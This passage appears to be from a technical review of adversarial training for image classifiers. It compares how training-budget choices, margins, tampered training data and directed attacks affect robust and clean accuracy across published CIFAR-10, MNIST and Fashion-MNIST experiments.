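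Two other methods use random noise. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added noise to every image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter, both in training and in use. Their best network scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack. Noise makes each gradient unreliable, so they also ran a version of AutoAttack that averages over many random draws, and the score fell to 73.00%. A much smaller network fell from 67.24% to 62.36%. *DIGN* (2026) reached 76.11% under AutoAttack with the same small network design, 29 points more than that design achieved with a standard form of adversarial training. The drops that Stalder and colleagues found show that the averaging test is more informative for methods that rely on noise.

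These scores may not be able to rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. They also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point. In roughly a tenth of attacked images, the original label no longer fitted what people saw. So a budget of 8/255, which is meant to leave the correct label unchanged, evidently changes it for some CIFAR-10 images. At 16/255 the share is probably larger, so part of the decline in accuracy beyond the training budget may come from images that no classifier should be expected to get right.

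### Stronger networks above 8/255

The leaderboard tests each CIFAR-10 network in this category only at 8/255. The best evidence on larger budgets comes from Stalder and colleagues, who tested several of their networks over a range of attack budgets, with and without the noise and filter. Without either, one of these networks scored 64.40% under AutoAttack at 8/255, well above the 2017 network.

Under the standard attacks, the advantage from the noise and filter grew as the budget rose past 8/255, even though training had never included such large changes. Stalder and colleagues suspected that the filter was hiding gradients, so they wrote an attack that builds adversarial examples on filtered images with no noise added. Their method still helped against this attack, but without the extra advantage at large budgets.

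MeanSparse shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. At its stronger setting, it improved the accuracy of the 18-layer network by 2.2 points at 8/255 and by 3.5 points at 16/255, where accuracy rose from 11.97% to 15.44%. Amini and colleagues ran their gradient-hiding checks at 8/255, so the gain at 16/255 is less certain to be real. They varied the attack budget only for the 18-layer networks, not for the one that holds the record.

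## Networks trained at several budgets and tested at all of them

The 2017 networks show what happens when a trained network meets a stronger attack. To choose a training budget, a developer needs to compare several networks trained at different budgets and tested against the same range of attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained such a set as a baseline for a single network that takes the budget as an extra input. Their networks lost more accuracy when the training budget was below the attack budget than when it was above it. The best training budget was usually equal to the attack budget, though an earlier set of experiments had found it to be higher.

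### Five training budgets and five attack budgets

Hou and Liu trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 five times, once normally and once with PGD at each of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They tested every network on clean images and under 20-step PGD at the same four budgets. Budgets in the table are in units of 1/255.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1 | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 |
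|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Each column fixes the attack budget and varies the training budget. Against an attack at 8/255, the network trained at 8/255 scores 43.10%, while the one trained at 2/255 scores 28.68%, which is 14.4 points lower. The gap is much smaller against an attack at 2/255, where the network trained at 8/255 scores 75.82% and the one trained at 2/255 scores 79.28%, a difference of 3.5 points. With no attack, the network trained at 8/255 is 11 points less accurate than one trained without adversarial examples.

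Each row follows one network as the attack grows. The network trained at 2/255 starts 7 points ahead of the one trained at 8/255 and ends 14 points behind, and the two are level somewhere between 2/255 and 4/255. At an attack budget of 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is already almost level with the one trained at 4/255, leading by 0.2 points. Hou and Liu also tested attacks at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, where that lead grew to 1.9, 3.9 and 5.4 points. It reached 6.5 points at 8/255.

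Adversarial training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under an attack at 2/255 from 8.94% to 76.80%. Further increases in the training budget help less. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points, improves accuracy under attacks at 8/255 by 6.5 points, and barely changes accuracy under attacks at 4/255.

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. This is fair for attacks above the training budget but too strong for attacks below it, since the network trained at 8/255 comes within 3.5 points of the best score at both 2/255 and 4/255.

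A developer who doesn't know which of the five attack budgets to expect would do best with a training budget of 4/255. That network has the highest average accuracy over the five columns, 70.62%, against 69.79% for the network trained at 8/255. It is also at most 6.6 points behind the best network in any column, while the one trained at 8/255 is 11 points behind on clean images. However, if the possible attacks ran up to 16/255, a larger training budget would probably do best.

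### The cost of guessing too low or too high

Hou and Liu repeated the experiment with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and on two harder datasets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost compared with the one trained at the attacker's budget.

| Dataset and network | Trained at 2, attacked at 8 | Trained at 8, attacked at 2 | Ordinary training, attacked at 8 | Trained at 8, no attack |
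|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.4 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 16.8 | 3.8 | 45.1 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 12.1 | 2.6 | 23.0 | 18.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 15.3 | 2.4 | 36.8 | 8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 24.3 | 2.0 | 39.6 | 10.0 |

Five budgets make ten pairs, and for each pair a developer can guess the attacker's budget too low or too high. Guessing too low was worse in all 60 pairs across the six rows.

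The nesting of allowed changes explains part of this. Every change allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at 8/255, so a network trained at 8/255 is at least as accurate against weaker attacks as it is at 8/255. Training at 2/255 gives no such guarantee at 8/255. The guarantee is loose, since it promises only 43.10% for the first network in the table, which scores 75.82% at 2/255. Most of the transfer to weaker attacks is therefore an experimental finding rather than a logical necessity.

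The linear classifier solved by hand had the same asymmetry only when the features that survive a large budget were nearly as accurate as the rest. CIFAR-100 nearly breaks that condition. Training a ResNet-18 at 8/255 lowers its clean accuracy by 19.8 points, from 75.42% to 55.62%, almost as much as the 20.1 points it gains under attack. Telling a hundred classes apart may depend more on fine detail that small changes can destroy, although Hou and Liu did not test this explanation.

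These losses also don't account for how often attacks happen. Suppose the only choice is between ordinary training and training at 8/255, and every attack uses the full 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 20% of the inputs. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 50%. If a system is rarely attacked, guessing the budget too low may therefore have the smaller expected loss, even though it loses more accuracy when an attack occurs. A developer who worries about a few very harmful errors would weigh these losses differently.

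These networks score much lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. At 8/255, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 falls from 43.10% to 31.29%. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network under the same attack, so Hou and Liu's networks are weak by the standards of the field. The asymmetry remains under AutoAttack but is smaller. When tested at 8/255, the network trained at 2/255 scores 13.3 points below the one trained at 8/255. When tested at 2/255, the network trained at 8/255 scores 6.9 points below the one trained at 2/255, which is twice the gap under PGD.

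### Training above the attack budget

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 12/255. They reported that the best training budget was always above the attack budget. For their ResNet-18, the best training budget was 2/255 against an attack at 1/255, 4/255 against 2/255, 5/255 against 3/255, 8/255 against 4/255, 9/255 against 5/255 and 11/255 against 6/255. This surprised them because they had expected the network trained at the largest budget to do best against every weaker attack.

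Here are the results for the even training budgets, again with 20-step PGD and in units of 1/255:

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 6 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 10 | Attack at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% | 9.63% | 4.28% |
| 4 | 88.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% | 24.41% | 15.48% |
| 6 | 86.35% | 77.77% | 67.82% | 55.59% | 44.29% | 33.58% | 24.16% |
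| 8 | 84.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% | 39.64% | 31.17% |
| 10 | 83.32% | 74.13% | 66.88% | 59.12% | 51.08% | 43.21% | 35.74% |
| 12 | 83.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% | 45.67% | 39.27% |

Against an attack at 8/255, accuracy was still rising at the largest training budget tested. The network trained at 12/255 scored 52.53%, 3.8 points above the matched network, which was trained at 8/255. Against attacks at 4/255 and 2/255, the gains over the matched networks were 3.0 and 1.2 points.

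The best training budget is hard to locate precisely because the curves are nearly flat at the top. For the attack at 6/255, the paper gives the best training budget as 11/255 in its main text and 9/255 in an appendix, but the highest score in its table is at 10/255. The four networks trained at 9/255 to 12/255 all score between 58.66% and 59.12%. On a test set of 10,000 images, differences of half a point can arise by chance.

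Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning." The developer picks the attack budget to defend against, trains networks at increasing budgets above it until the error on held-out images under that attack starts to rise, and uses the last network before the rise. This requires training several networks, but it protects against choosing too large a training budget. At an attack budget of 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 is 6.8 points worse than the one trained at 2/255. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached its limit sooner. Against an attack at 8/255, its accuracy peaked at 55.81% with a training budget of 10/255 and dropped to 54.67% at 12/255.

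The advice to overdesign also depends on knowing the attack budget. A developer who expects attacks at 2/255 would train at 4/255, and that network is only 36.20% accurate against attacks at 8/255.

### Comparing the two sets of experiments

Hou and Liu report that the network trained at the test budget nearly always does best, while Sridhar and colleagues report that it never does. Their different training ranges explain part of this conflict. Hou and Liu trained no network above 8/255, so their results can't show a gain from training above the test budget in the case where Sridhar and colleagues found the largest one.

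Their other columns contain exceptions of the kind Sridhar and colleagues describe. At an attack budget of 4/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 beats the matched network, trained at 4/255, by 0.2 points under PGD and 0.9 under AutoAttack. The three datasets and two networks give 18 columns with attacks at 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255. In six of them, the next larger training budget gives the best score under PGD, with gains of up to 1.6 points. In the other twelve, the matched network leads the one trained at the next larger budget by at most 1.7 points. No smaller training budget beats the matched one.

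The results still disagree, even though Hou and Liu also tried the training budgets that worked best for Sridhar and colleagues against attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Doubling the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 gained Sridhar and colleagues 3.0 points against an attack at 4/255, but gained Hou and Liu only 0.2. Against an attack at 2/255, doubling helped by 1.2 points in the older experiments and hurt by 0.7 in the newer ones.

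The length of training is a likely cause. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, and cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. They don't mention stopping early. Rice and colleagues made the same two cuts in their overfitting experiment, and accuracy under attack peaked shortly after the first. Sridhar and colleagues kept the network from close to that point, at epoch 76, just after their first cut at epoch 75.

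The scores of the matched networks fit this explanation. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 networks are 2.2 points more accurate than those of Sridhar and colleagues at 1/255 and 1.4 points more accurate at 2/255. The two are equal at 4/255, and Hou and Liu's is 5.7 points less accurate at 8/255. Long training seems to have helped the networks with small training budgets, which behave more like ordinary networks, and harmed those with large ones. If so, the two schedules biased the comparison in opposite directions, and the true benefit of overshooting probably lies between the two results. The experiments also differ in other settings, such as batch size, so confirming this would require repeating one of them with the other's schedule.

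### The clean accuracy of the overdesigned networks

Overdesigning appears to lower clean accuracy only slightly in Sridhar and colleagues' paper. They describe their networks as having similar clean accuracies, around 85%, and the one trained at 12/255 has 83.50%, 1.1 points less than the one trained at 8/255. There are reasons to doubt that this holds in general.

Their ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 85.58%, lower than the networks trained adversarially at 1/255 to 6/255 and nearly 10 points below Hou and Liu's. It trained for only 50 epochs, and the schedule in the appendix first lowers the learning rate at epoch 75, so training apparently ended before the point where accuracy usually improves most. This makes the network a poor baseline for measuring how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The network trained at 1/255 is also nearly 5 points less accurate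 on clean images than Hou and Liu's, which makes the decline in clean accuracy from small to large budgets look smaller than it is.

The clean accuracy of the network trained at 12/255 is also odd because an attack at 2/255 lowers it by 12.5 points, while each further 2/255 lowers accuracy by only 6 or 7. The network trained at 8/255 has no such large initial drop. If the accuracy of the network trained at 12/255 declined as evenly, its clean accuracy would be about 77%.

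In other experiments, clean accuracy fell much more as the training budget grew. *SORA* (2026) reports results for N-FGSM, a training method that takes a single attack step from a noisy starting point. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.40% at a training budget of 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255. At 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 48.73%, almost identical to that of Sridhar and colleagues' network. But raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for their network. A developer might accept losing 1 point of clean accuracy to gain 4 points under attack, but a loss of 10 points is much harder to justify.

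Training slightly above the attacker's budget is safer than training far above it, and there is some evidence that it helps against attacks stronger than 20-step PGD. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 and tested them all at 8/255 with a combination of attacks that included AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.80% for the network trained at 8/255 to 51.65% at 8.8/255 and 51.81% at 9.6/255, while clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 82.13% and 83.60%. With extra training images, the gain in accuracy under attack was less than half a percentage point.

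### Two budgets on clothing images

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran a small version of the same comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network had two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one version normally and two with 20-step PGD, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, then attacked each version with 20-step PGD from three random starting points per image.

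| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 0.1 | Attack at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Accuracy falls sharply here when the attack budget exceeds the training budget. Against attacks at 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 scores 60 points lower than the network trained at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the gap was far smaller for every network trained at half the attack budget. The drop resembles the MNIST network's sudden loss of accuracy, perhaps for a similar reason, since many pixels in these pictures are plain black background.

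Overestimating the attacker's budget improves accuracy under attack. Against an attack at 0.1, the network trained at 0.2 is 2.3 points more accurate than the one trained at 0.1, and its clean accuracy is only 1.6 points lower. The results show that robustness does not transfer to attacks stronger than the one used in training, but they do not support Durgule's broader conclusion that it does not transfer across budgets.

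The training objective may have contributed to the gain. Durgule gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones, so a network with a training budget of 0.1 was trained on a mixture of clean images and images attacked at 0.1. A larger budget could make up for the weight on clean images. With one small network and two budgets, the experiment can't separate this effect from a general benefit of training with a larger budget than the attacker's.

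### A training budget of half the attack budget

An older paper, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), reports a contrary result. It trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, attacked them all at 8/255, and found the one trained at 4/255 to be the most robust. Under 100-step PGD, that network scored 60.1%, compared with 52.9% for the one trained at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.0% compared with 90.8%. The scores were averages over three training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Training at 4/255 also did best on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

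Their training differed from the standard method in both the images and the labels. To alter an image, they started from a random point within the budget and took one full-size step towards the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. The standard method takes several small steps away from the correct class.

Wang and Zhang also changed the training targets. Normally the target is a probability of 1 for the correct class. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 0.9 and spread the rest over the other classes, giving almost none to the most plausible wrong one. They wanted the loss to change as little as possible when the image changes, because they suspected that small gradients make a network robust.

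Small gradients can also make a network merely look robust to PGD. To check for this, Wang and Zhang tried attacks with up to 1,000 steps and with a second loss function, and their best network, trained for longer at 4/255, still scored 59.3%. But when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on two of Wang and Zhang's networks trained at 4/255, accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93% for one and from 58.6% to 29.35% for the other.

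On the network with the reported 66.9%, AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 69.62%, but the version with the other loss, which targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 29.73%.

This network, at about 27%, is no more robust than an ordinary network trained with PGD at the same budget. Hou and Liu's networks trained at 4/255 scored 26.78% with ResNet-18 and 31.49% with WideResNet-28-10, the design that Wang and Zhang used, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Hou and Liu's WideResNet trained at 8/255 scored 37.51%.

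Croce and Hein did not test the version of Wang and Zhang's network trained at 8/255, so nobody knows which of the two would do better under AutoAttack. The result for 12/255 is also doubtful. Wang and Zhang noticed that at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255 their one-step training caused label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the pattern of the attack. Such a network looks robust to one-step attacks but has little protection against others, so the 12/255 network's poor score reflects the training algorithm at least as much as the budget.

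## Training at a somewhat larger budget than the expected attack

Sridhar and colleagues got their best results by training above the attack budget, but their experiments don't show when this should work. Two kinds of error in the training data can justify a safety margin: the images are only a sample of those the network will process, and someone may have tampered with them. But when there are few training images and the attack targets the features that identify the class, a larger training budget can reduce accuracy under attack.

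### A margin for sampling error

Rice and colleagues' network became less robust on test images late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this problem to sampling error, the difference between the training set and the population of images it came from. The paper introduces a training loss that allows for this error.

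Their loss is the worst average loss that an imaginary adversary can cause in two moves. First, the adversary changes the training images by at most ε on average. Standard adversarial training limits the change to each image, but here the adversary can change some images by more than ε if it changes others by less. The smallest average change needed to turn one collection of images into another is a Wasserstein distance. Second, the adversary gives some images more weight and others less. A number γ limits this reweighting, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reweighting accounts for kinds of image that are too rare in the training set.

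Theorem 5 of the paper applies to any extra budget σ above zero. With high probability over the choice of training set, whatever the network's weights,

average loss on new images attacked at ε ≤ two-move training loss at budget ε + σ

The theorem assumes that the training images are independent draws from the same population as the test images, and that the set of possible images is bounded. It doesn't require the loss to be smooth.

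The proof bounds how far the attacked test images can be from the training set. By a standard result on large random samples, moving the training images by σ on average and then reweighting them within γ can, with high probability, reproduce the true population. An attacker at test time moves each image by at most ε more. Liu and colleagues use an earlier lemma to put both movements before the reweighting, and the triangle inequality limits their total to ε + σ. The adversary in training could therefore have produced the attacked test images, so their average loss can't exceed the worst-case training loss.

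The theorem gives a reason for a margin but not a usable size for it. It bounds the chance of failure by e^(−γn) · (4/δ)^m, where n is the number of training images, δ is a small distance that grows with σ, and m is the number of regions of radius δ needed to cover all possible images. The bound is informative only when it is below 1. For CIFAR-10, with the paper's γ of 0.1 and an L∞ margin of 2/255, δ is at most 1/255, so m would have to be below about 720. But two different photographs almost always differ by more than 2/255 at some pixel, so they can't share a region, and the 50,000 training images alone need close to 50,000 regions. This count holds even though, as Liu and colleagues point out, CIFAR-10 images vary along only about 26 dimensions rather than 3,072.

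The theorem also shows only that a margin is sufficient. Liu and colleagues describe a larger training budget as generally necessary, but that necessity doesn't follow from an upper bound. The bound also applies to their two-move loss, not the standard adversarial loss.

They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an approximate version of their loss, and compared them with three alternatives. The scores are accuracies under AutoAttack.

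| Training method, all at 8/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 6/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 41.62% | 53.30% | 65.18% |
| Wasserstein limit only | 42.81% | 53.80% | 64.92% |
| Reweighting only | 41.99% | 53.70% | 65.09% |
| Both | 44.06% | 55.09% | 65.76% |

Liu and colleagues present these results as support for Theorem 5, but the support is weak because any network does at least as well against a smaller attack budget. The new loss's advantage over standard PGD also shrinks as the attack budget falls further below the training budget, from 2.4 points at 8/255 to 0.6 at 4/255.

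An experiment in the paper's appendix tests a margin directly. It holds the attack at 8/255 and raises the training budget.

| Training budget | Standard PGD, no attack | Standard PGD, AutoAttack | New loss, no attack | New loss, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.80% | 41.62% | 83.34% | 44.06% |
| 10/255 | 82.32% | 43.17% | 80.58% | 45.86% |
| 12/255 | 79.55% | 44.48% | 76.33% | 46.87% |

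Training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 gained both methods nearly 3 points under attack, and cost them 5 and 7 points of clean accuracy.

These scores appear to come from the end of 200 epochs, after overfitting had set in. Under 10-step PGD at 8/255, the standard network trained at 8/255 reached 52.91% at its best and ended at 45.16%, while the one trained at 12/255 ended at 48.99%. Stopping early would therefore have gained about twice as much as the 3.8 points gained from the larger budget. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of the larger budget, though, because Sridhar and colleagues kept networks from early in training and still gained about 3.8 points from the same increase under a similar attack.

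### Smaller margins and more data

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that training slightly above 8/255, with early stopping, raised accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by about 1 point. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, since repeated runs at the matched budget had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The researchers kept the better of two networks at each larger budget but averaged ten runs at 8/255. That difference in selection would account for only about a tenth of a point.

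With 500,000 extra training images, accuracy under attack was 58.41% when the training budget matched the attack budget, 58.72% when training used 8.8/255, and 58.77% when it used 9.6/255. Clean accuracy fell from 90.93% to 90.16% and then 89.39%. If training at a larger budget compensates for sampling error, it should help less as the training set grows, and these results suggest this. But gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points are hard to distinguish from chance when repeated runs vary by 0.25 points.

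The gain from a larger budget also depends on the training loss. TRADES, a widely used alternative to standard adversarial training, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities, with a coefficient that sets the balance. Trained at 8/255 without extra images, TRADES reached 51.91% accuracy under attack, almost the same as standard adversarial training at 9.6/255. The researchers noticed no similar gain from training TRADES at larger budgets, though they didn't publish those scores. They suggest that its penalty may already trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as a larger budget does in standard adversarial training. They also consider the effect of the training budget largely under-explored.

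### A margin for altered training images

Sampling error is accidental, but an organisation might also alter training images on purpose before releasing them, to stop competitors from training robust networks on them. Tao and colleagues asked how large a training budget would restore robustness to attacks of size up to ε if someone had changed each training image by up to ε but left the labels correct.

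In their model of strong and weak features, adversarial training at ε cancels the saboteur's shift but leaves the weak features in use. Removing them requires a budget of ε + η, where η is the size of the weak features' means.

Training at a somewhat larger budget can greatly improve accuracy under attack. Suppose the data has one strong feature with mean 1 and 300 weak features with mean 0.1, all with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.25, and ε is 0.2. A classifier trained on the altered data with a budget of 0.2 gets fewer than one in 100,000 attacked inputs right. With a training budget of 0.3, it uses only the strong feature and gets 99.9% right.

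A budget of ε + η works for this model, but Tao and colleagues also proved that 2ε is enough for any data and any classifier. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image and the saboteur raises it to 108. Training at 8/255 covers values from 100 to 116, but an attacker working from the original image can lower the value to 92, outside that range. Training at 16/255 covers 92 to 124, which includes everything the attacker can reach. In general, the region of size 2ε around an altered image contains the region of size ε around the original. The worst-case loss at 2ε on the altered images is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss at ε on the originals, so training that makes the first low makes the second low too.

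The proof doesn't show that training can achieve a low loss at 2ε, which is difficult on CIFAR-10 when 2ε is 16/255. It also covers only the training images, as does the basic guarantee of adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues first trained a network briefly at 2/255. They then ran PGD in reverse, changing every training image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss. Finally, they trained new 18-layer residual networks on the altered images and attacked those networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack.

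| CIFAR-10 training images | Training budget | No attack | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

At the usual budget, the alteration lowered accuracy under attack by 11.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 5.9. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the altered data were better. The alteration also lowered accuracy on other datasets, from 50.50% to 35.43% on photographed house numbers and from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100.

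Training at 14/255 more than made up the loss on CIFAR-10. Standard adversarial training did best at that budget and TRADES did best at 12/255, so Tao and colleagues suggest a practical range of 1.5ε to 1.75ε. They don't report a score for training at 14/255 on the original images. Larger budgets can also help on unaltered data, so part of the 13-point recovery may be unrelated to the tampering.

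Tao and colleagues ran a further test that supports their explanation that networks learn fragile features from the altered images. They used a trained network to build a dataset in which only the fragile features it had learned matched the labels. They then trained a fresh network on that dataset and tested it on ordinary images. It scored 56.77% when the features came from a network trained on altered images, and 27.46% when they came from one trained on the originals.

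The saboteur must alter most of the training set to do much damage. Under 20-step PGD, networks trained at 8/255 scored 50.63% with no images altered, 46.98% with 60% altered, and 37.61% with all altered. Altering 20% did almost no damage.

### Attacks on the signal itself

The attacks so far can change every part of the input. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied "directed attacks" in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. These attacks concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class, without changing the correct label. An example is a shadow that falls on the bird in a bird photograph. When training examples are scarce, adversarial training against such attacks can leave a classifier less accurate under attack than ordinary training would.

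In their linear model, the first input value is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining d − 1 values are random noise with standard deviation s and no relation to the label. The attacker can change only the first value, and by less than r/2, so a classifier that used only the sign of that value would never be wrong.

Training doesn't find that classifier, because the model assumes fewer training examples than noise values. With so many noise values, some weighted sum of them separates the training examples perfectly by accident. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the classifier with the largest margin on the training examples, and that classifier combines the signal with the accidental pattern. If the noise alone separates the examples with margin g, the classifier weights signal and noise in the ratio

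(r/2 − ε_train) : g

Adversarial training moves every example towards the boundary by ε_train along the signal, and leaves the noise as it was. The signal looks weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise, which is useless on new examples. The error rate under attack is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_attack)(r/2 − ε_train) / (s·g) )

and for any attack budget below r/2, it rises as the training budget grows towards r/2. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker could change all the features, so training subtracted ε from all of them and the weak ones vanished first. Here it subtracts ε only from the one feature worth keeping.

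One of the paper's simulations uses 1,000 input values, 50 training examples and r = 12. With s = 1, g is about 4.5. Against an attack budget of 4, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4% after ordinary training, 4% after training at a budget of 2, 19% at 4 and 33% at 5. More training examples make g smaller, because noise is less likely to separate a larger set by accident.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird, but not the background, by adding a constant of up to 0.3 to its pixel values. With 20 training images, error under attack rose with the training budget. A larger budget made attacks slightly less likely to change the network's answer, but the network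 made many more mistakes on unaltered images. In the 2022 version of the paper, Clarysse and colleagues reported that adversarial training helped when there were more than about 200 training images.

With motion blur on the bird, adversarial training similarly did harm at 20 images and helped at 50. Early stopping didn't remove the effect. Under ordinary L∞ and L2 attacks, however, adversarial training helped even with few images, so this result is not a reason to avoid training with a margin in the usual CIFAR-10 setting.

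### When a margin pays

Training at a larger budget than the expected attack usually lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack, so its value depends on how common attacks are. The table compares the larger training budgets with training at 8/255, using Liu and colleagues' standard networks (no early stopping), the networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (early stopping) and Tao and colleagues' networks (altered images). The last column gives the share of inputs that attackers must alter, at the full 8/255, before the larger budget gives higher overall accuracy.

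| Conditions | Training budget | Points gained under attack | Points lost with no attack | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 10/255 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |
| No early stopping | 12/255 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| Early stopping | 9.6/255 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 55% |
| Early stopping, 500,000 extra images | 9.6/255 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 81% |
| Altered training images | 14/255 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 38% |

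The case for a margin is strongest when the developer can't trust the training images. If someone may have altered them by up to a certain amount, adding that amount to the training budget is always enough in principle, though adding somewhat less worked better in practice. The developer should choose the budget using held-out images from a trusted source, since altered images could make a fragile network look robust.

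If the data is trustworthy, a margin over the expected attack budget suits a developer who uses standard adversarial training on a limited dataset, expects L∞ attacks of a known size, and cares much more about errors under attack than about ordinary ones. The margin helps less with plentiful data or with TRADES, and it lowers overall accuracy if attacks are rare. It has to stay modest, because training can fail outright at large enough budgets. If the attack targets the object itself and there are only a few dozen training images, even a training budget equal to the attack budget may be too large, so the developer should compare the resulting model with an ordinarily trained one before using it.

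## Training at budgets so large that learning fails

A developer who doesn't know how strong the attacks will be might want to train at the largest budget that could matter. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) is mainly about an attack measured in a different norm, but Sharma and Chen also retrained Mądry and colleagues' MNIST digit network at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested each version with PGD at its own training budget.

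| Training and attack budget | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.53% | 99.38% |
| 0.2 | 92.65% | 99.00% |
| 0.3 | 91.14% | 98.16% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |
| All others from 0.4 to 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

At a training budget of 0.4, the network stops learning. The MNIST test set contains 10,000 digits, of which 1,135 are 1s and 1,028 are 7s, so a network that always answers "1" scores 11.35% and one that always answers "7" scores 10.28%. No attack can change the answers of such a network, but they are useless because they are the same for every image.

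Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest workable budget for this network. The training procedure doesn't depend on what people can see, so their observation that larger changes are plainly visible doesn't explain the limit. Training can fail because the attacker can erase all the information in the image, because the network is too small to be robust, or because the training algorithm doesn't find a robust network that exists. At 0.4, the evidence suggests that the training algorithm is the cause.

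### The grey-image limit

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than always naming the most common class. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to reject an earlier paper's figure of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which came from tests with FGSM alone.

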